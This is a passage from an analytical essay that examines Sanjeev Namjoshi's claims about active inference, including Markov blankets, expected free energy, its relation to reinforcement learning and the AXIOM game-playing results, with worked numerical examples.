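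The label can also mislead. An agent might search for raw materials when they ran short, or store some before a regular period of damage. The loop does neither, and its wall decays if the supply stops. Bruineberg and colleagues mention a similar case, in which Baltieri and two co-authors showed that a steam engine's speed governor can be described mathematically as performing active inference, and asked what anyone gains by describing it that way. Namjoshi would probably answer that a shared vocabulary lets researchers place simple and complex systems on one scale, since he speaks of a hierarchy of agency. That is convenient, but it doesn't tell researchers anything new about the loop.

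He does avoid reifying the loop's boundary, because he distinguishes its physical wall from its statistical boundary, and the two need not coincide. The compounds and the raw materials outside both affect the state of the wall. Under the rule Friston used in 2013 to find blankets, the blanket includes any other cause of the compounds' effects. The raw materials are such a cause, like the doctor's hammer, so they belong to the blanket even while they float outside the wall.

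Usefulness is harder to defend as a standard in law, where Namjoshi thinks definitions of agency matter most. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that people might wrongly treat a machine as being like us, or fail to recognise one that is. If calling something an agent is only a modelling choice, neither would be a factual mistake, so his worry makes sense only if there is also something to discover about the machine itself.

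### "As if" and "literally"

In the same conversation Namjoshi warned that people often confuse the claim that neurons literally carry out the mathematics with the claim that the mathematics is a model that helps researchers understand behaviour. Eight months earlier, in *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*, he had made the first claim himself, saying that the brain "literally" calculates free energy. Elsewhere in that interview he said that the brain is a model or at least behaves as if it were one, depending on one's philosophy, but he did not qualify the claim about calculation in this way. He did not clearly abandon that claim later, since he also told Machine Learning Street Talk that free energy is a quantity "the brain can compute".

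The two claims need different evidence. For the "as if" claim, a model only has to predict what an animal does, preferably better than rival models. In the rain example, an animal that senses wetness should end up with a belief in rain of 0.659, and a researcher might infer that belief from how readily it takes shelter. But an animal could reach 0.659 by applying Bayes' theorem directly, by adjusting its belief step by step to lower free energy, or by having learned one fixed response to wetness. Its final behaviour would be the same in all three cases.

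To establish the literal claim, researchers have to look inside the brain. They could look for predictive coding, a mechanism Namjoshi offers in which each layer of the cortex predicts the activity of the layer below and separate "error neurons" signal the mismatch. In the rain example, an animal that lowers free energy step by step would pass through intermediate beliefs, guided by the slope of free energy. The size of the slope falls from 1.50 at a belief of 0.3 to 0.66 at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.6, and reaches zero at 0.659. Neurons whose activity shrank in the same way would be evidence for gradual inference, especially if disturbing them changed the belief as the model predicts.

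Even that would not show that the brain calculates free energy, because a system can follow the slope of free energy without representing its value, just as a ball rolls downhill without representing its height. A signal carrying only the slope would settle at zero whether the animal had sensed wetness or dryness, while one carrying free energy would settle at the surprisal of the observation, which is 0.892 nats for wetness and 0.528 for dryness. An experiment would have to find such a difference to support what Namjoshi said about the brain.

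## From the principle to working agents, and whether they scale

An engineer doesn't need to know whether neurons calculate free energy. Namjoshi said in *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* that biological plausibility doesn't really matter from a machine learning angle, and that the question is whether the method does what people want. But the free energy principle doesn't tell an engineer how to build anything. If it is true a priori, it can't favour one working design over another, so two engineers who accept it can build very different agents.

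### What the engineer has to choose

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Before it can minimise free energy, its engineer has to make at least five choices:

- The generative model. The engineer decides which hidden states there are (the robot's position, the dirt, the battery charge), how they change and what the sensors register in each. Namjoshi told Machine Learning Street Talk that people write these parts by hand for simple agents, and that the field is moving towards agents that learn them.
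- The family of approximate beliefs, such as Gaussians, or beliefs that treat every unknown as independent of the others.
- Continuous or discrete time. Early continuous models used differential equations and treated action as a reflex. By Namjoshi's account, Friston and his collaborators turned to discrete models from about 2013 because they wanted agents that plan, and planning is easier with sums and matrices than with integrals.
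- The preferences, which are a probability distribution over outcomes. A clean floor might get 0.9 and a dirty one 0.1.
- The score for comparing plans.

These choices can change what the robot believes. Suppose it finds a puddle, and its model implies that either a pipe leaked or someone spilled a drink, with equal probability and never both. If the engineer makes the robot treat the two causes as independent, it can't represent "one or the other". It then minimizes free energy by becoming certain that one cause occurred and the other didn't. Either choice gives the same free energy, 0.693 nats above surprisal. If the robot could represent the dependence between the causes, it would correctly remain undecided.

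### How an agent scores a plan

Variational free energy needs an observation, and a plan's observations haven't arrived yet. Active inference agents therefore compare plans by expected free energy:

G = −E[ln p(outcome)] − expected information gain

The first part is the expected negative log probability of the plan's outcomes under the agent's preferences. The second is how much the agent expects those outcomes to change its beliefs, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after observing them and its beliefs before. The agent favours plans with low scores.

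Suppose the robot doesn't know whether a door is open and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can wait or look, and both plans lead to an outcome with a preferred probability of 0.3, which contributes −ln 0.3 = 1.204 nats. The robot learns nothing by waiting, so waiting scores 1.204. Looking tells it whether the door is open, which is worth ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so looking scores 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. The robot picks the plan with the lower score, so it looks. Once it knows the answer, a second look would gain no information, so both plans would score 1.204 and the robot would no longer prefer looking.

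### Whether the score follows from free energy

Proponents usually justify this score with a reductio like the one Namjoshi uses for living things. They argue that an agent that didn't expect to minimise free energy in the future wouldn't be a free energy minimiser. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) replied that this argument only works if everyone agrees on what free energy in the future is, and that expected free energy isn't the natural candidate.

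Their candidate, the "free energy of the future", is variational free energy averaged over the observations expected under a plan. It can't fall below the expected surprisal, just as variational free energy can't fall below surprisal. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain. In the door example, the free energy of the future is 1.204 for both plans, so it gives the robot no reason to look. The robot prefers to look only because expected free energy subtracts the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

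The subtraction also lets an agent lower its expected free energy through information gain without making its observations any less surprising. Looking, for example, has an expected free energy of 0.511, well below its expected surprisal of 1.204. An agent that minimised the free energy of the future would instead penalise information gain. Among plans that predicted observations equally accurately, it would choose the one from which it learned least.

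Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with a score that measures the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it prefers. This score keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives. They don't object to curious agents, or to expected free energy as a practical score.

Bert de Vries, an electrical engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, gives a later reply in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026). He derives expected free energy from variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the generative model. One prior makes plans more probable if they leave many future states possible, and the other makes states more probable if observations there are informative. Minimising variational free energy in the ordinary way then gives a belief about plans that depends on expected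 free energy, a penalty for straying from what the agent has learned, and habit.

This derivation answers the complaint that planning needs a separate objective, but it doesn't show that the principle requires curiosity, because the engineer still adds it, now through the model's priors instead of the score. These priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand. De Vries offers a second justification, that large agents made of smaller ones respond almost deterministically, so their remaining uncertainty is about the world and gives them a reason to explore. That argument requires the whole collection to have a steady state and a Markov blanket, and nobody can assume that a given robot has them.

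### Exploration and temperature

Namjoshi told Machine Learning Street Talk that an active inference agent explores without "ad hoc temperature parameters", because exploration emerges from the equation for expected free energy. In reinforcement learning, a temperature parameter controls how randomly an agent acts. The lower it is, the more often the agent takes the action that looks best.

He is right about one kind of exploration. The robot looks at the door because looking is informative, and no random choice is involved. But standard discrete models also turn each plan's score G into a probability of choosing that plan, proportional to exp(−γG). Here γ is a precision parameter, the inverse of temperature. The robot looks two times in three with γ = 1, 94 per cent of the time with γ = 4, and only 54 per cent with γ = 0.25. A formula without γ, like the one de Vries gives, in effect sets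 it to 1.

Namjoshi could answer that the agent can infer its precision, since he says minimising free energy works for any unknown quantity in the model. That would make the parameter less ad hoc, but the engineer would still have to supply a prior for it.

The preferences also control how much the agent explores. Settling a 50/50 question counts as much as doubling an outcome's preferred probability. If the engineer raises the preferred probability of the waiting outcome from 0.3 to 0.7, waiting scores 0.357, which beats 0.511, so the robot becomes more likely to wait. An engineer who wants a more curious robot can flatten its preferences, much as a reinforcement learning engineer would increase a bonus for exploring.

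### How different this is from reinforcement learning

Active inference is close to a group of reinforcement learning methods known as control as inference. In those methods, the agent's model has an extra yes-or-no variable for whether the agent acted optimally, and "yes" becomes exponentially more probable as reward increases. The agent assumes "yes" and infers which actions would explain it. Millidge and colleagues point out that an active inference agent instead builds its preferences into its predictions. But if the engineer sets the log probability of each preferred outcome equal to its reward, give or take a constant, the first part of expected free energy is expected reward with the sign reversed.

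That leaves the information term as the main difference. Reinforcement learning researchers have often added information gain to their objectives too, as Millidge and colleagues note, though usually as a separate bonus with only an intuitive justification. The host of Machine Learning Street Talk told Namjoshi that another researcher, Jeff Beck, had admitted that an active inference agent resembles one kind of reinforcement learning agent. Namjoshi didn't dispute this. He said active inference treats the whole problem as inference, and he had earlier said that the information term separates the two.

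de Vries sees a further advantage in not having to design a reward function, which is notoriously difficult to get right. But someone still has to specify the preferences, and for most of the paper de Vries assumes that the practitioner does so. An engineer who would have rewarded the vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt, and so taught it to spill dirt and collect it again, could make the same mistake with a preference for sensing dirt in the nozzle.

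Namjoshi's description makes active inference sound less distinctive than its reputation suggests. When Hidden Layers asked him about common misconceptions, he began with the belief that the subject is too complicated to understand. He said that without the biology and the other fields, it is a "simple and elegant" machine learning mechanism that any machine learning engineer would recognise. He related it to time series models and to partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics for acting when the state of the world is hidden.

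That is a good answer to someone put off by the jargon, but it leaves open what the principle contributes. Variational inference came from statistics and machine learning, and the information term needs its own justification. The free energy tradition mostly adds a way to combine these parts, with one objective for perception, learning and action, and goals expressed as predictions. De Vries argues that this could spare engineers a lot of work. A typical learning robot has separate modules for vision, planning, motor control and learning, and faults often arise where they meet.

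If that benefit is real, it comes from having a single objective, and an engineer can adopt one without believing that everything that persists minimises free energy. De Vries describes a way to get to active inference from the rules of probability, without the physics. The principle may still be a useful source of ideas, but, as with DishBrain, a success would support only active inference.

### Namjoshi's bet on efficiency

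In 2024, Namjoshi acknowledged how little active inference agents could do. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that the field began in behavioural neuroscience, so researchers built the early models for very simple experiments. He compared it to deep learning around 2006, when the ideas looked promising but the breakthroughs hadn't come, and said the field needed more people. On Hidden Layers, he said active inference looked likely to be far more efficient than deep learning and that he would bet on it in the long term. But he said it was "not there yet", because its supporters still had to prove it was better.

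Planning is one obstacle. A robot with four possible moves has 256 plans of four moves, about a million of ten moves and about a trillion of twenty moves. Namjoshi pointed out that reinforcement learning has the same problem, and that an agent can ignore plans it would be very unlikely to choose.

Perception is another, because the agent has to minimise free energy again for every observation. Amortised inference avoids this by training a neural network to output the approximate beliefs directly. In the rain example, a trained network would give the probability of rain in a single step, as 0.659 for wetness and 0.051 for dryness. Namjoshi said that the earliest attempts to scale active inference used neural networks in this way and had shown some promise. But the network can be badly wrong about observations unlike those it trained on, and training it may take as much data as ordinary deep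 learning. An active inference agent that relies on large networks could therefore lose the efficiency that Namjoshi is betting on.

Namjoshi said his reason for expecting efficiency was speculative. Deep networks are usually discriminative, he said, so they learn to label inputs, whereas a generative model can capture how causes produce data. An agent with a model of how causes work would need fewer examples and therefore less computing.

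The contrast with deep learning is weaker than he suggested. Many deep networks are generative, including OpenAI's Sora, the video generator that his host brought up moments later. And a generative model doesn't necessarily capture causes. The joint probability of rain and wetness is 0.27 whether one calculates it as 0.3 × 0.9, from rain to wetness, or as 0.41 × 0.659, from wetness to rain, so the two versions fit the data equally well. An agent could tell them apart by pouring water on the ground and seeing that no rain follows, but a reinforcement learning agent can do that too.

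### AXIOM

*AXIOM*, a May 2025 paper by Conor Heins and colleagues, directly tests the efficiency claim. It describes an agent of the same name that learns simple video games without a neural network. Heins and at least two co-authors listed addresses at VERSES, the company Namjoshi had joined, in the paper.

The agent consists of four statistical models. One groups the pixels on the screen into objects by colour and position, and another sorts the objects into types. A third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The last uses an object's position, the nearest other object and the player's action to predict which motion the object will follow next and what reward will result. When no entry in a model explains a new observation well enough, the agent adds one. Every 500 frames, it looks for entries in the last model to merge. To choose an action, it simulates between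 64 and 512 futures and picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

The authors wrote ten games with help from a large language model and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn. They compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data: BBF, which has no model of the game, and DreamerV3, which learns one with neural networks. The table gives the total reward in each game, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the rewards for AXIOM without the information term.

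| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

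AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and lost to both in Cross and Drive, although the authors write that it matched or beat both in every game. Its lead is large in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. In Bounce and Impact, its lead over DreamerV3 is small compared with the variation between runs.

These results support Namjoshi on data, at least for games like these, but they are mixed on computing. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, but planning takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds. For 10,000 steps on the same type of chip, AXIOM therefore takes 45 to 92 minutes, while BBF takes about 23 and DreamerV3 takes 174. In the games where AXIOM leads, BBF might need many more steps to match its scores, so AXIOM could still take less computing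 time.

It is harder to say how much of the success is due to active inference. AXIOM has built-in assumptions that the screen contains objects, that they move in simple ways and that each is affected mainly by its nearest neighbour. The games contain single-coloured shapes that behave this way, but BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn all of this from pixels. Adding more built-in knowledge, by tuning the distance at which objects interact to suit each game, raised AXIOM's scores to −18 in Cross and −22 in Drive, better than both BBF and DreamerV3.

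The information term, which Namjoshi considers distinctive, did little to raise AXIOM's scores. AXIOM's average was higher without it in eight of the ten games, though most of the differences are within the variation between runs. According to the paper, curiosity sometimes led the agent into informative situations that lost it points. Removing the merging step had a much larger effect in some games, cutting the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM is therefore good evidence for learning with a compact model of objects but weak evidence for choosing plans by expected free energy. A deep reinforcement learning agent given the same descriptions of objects would be a fairer comparison.

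Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions by hand. They hope later versions will learn these assumptions from data and move on to Atari games and Minecraft, which DreamerV3's developers had already used as tests.

### The engineering case in 2026

de Vries takes up a different side of efficiency, the computing that a robot has to do while its battery drains and its sensors fail. The proposal is to draw the generative model as a network in which each part communicates only with its neighbours. Each part updates its beliefs when a message arrives, so the robot can stop at any moment and act on the beliefs it has. In an example with seven variables of ten values each, calculating the belief about one variable directly takes about a million operations, while passing messages takes a few hundred. The saving depends on each variable having few neighbours, and it shrinks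 as more things in the world affect one another.

The paper's main example is a team of football-playing robots, which de Vries sketches but did not build. The paper doesn't compare its approach with other methods, and de Vries calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". Small experiments had shown most of the claimed advantages, but nobody had yet tested them thoroughly in large physical systems working in real time. De Vries also reports a shortage of reliable software and suitably trained engineers. Namjoshi had said two years earlier that the field had to prove itself against deep learning, and de Vries, one of its advocates, still described that as work to be done.
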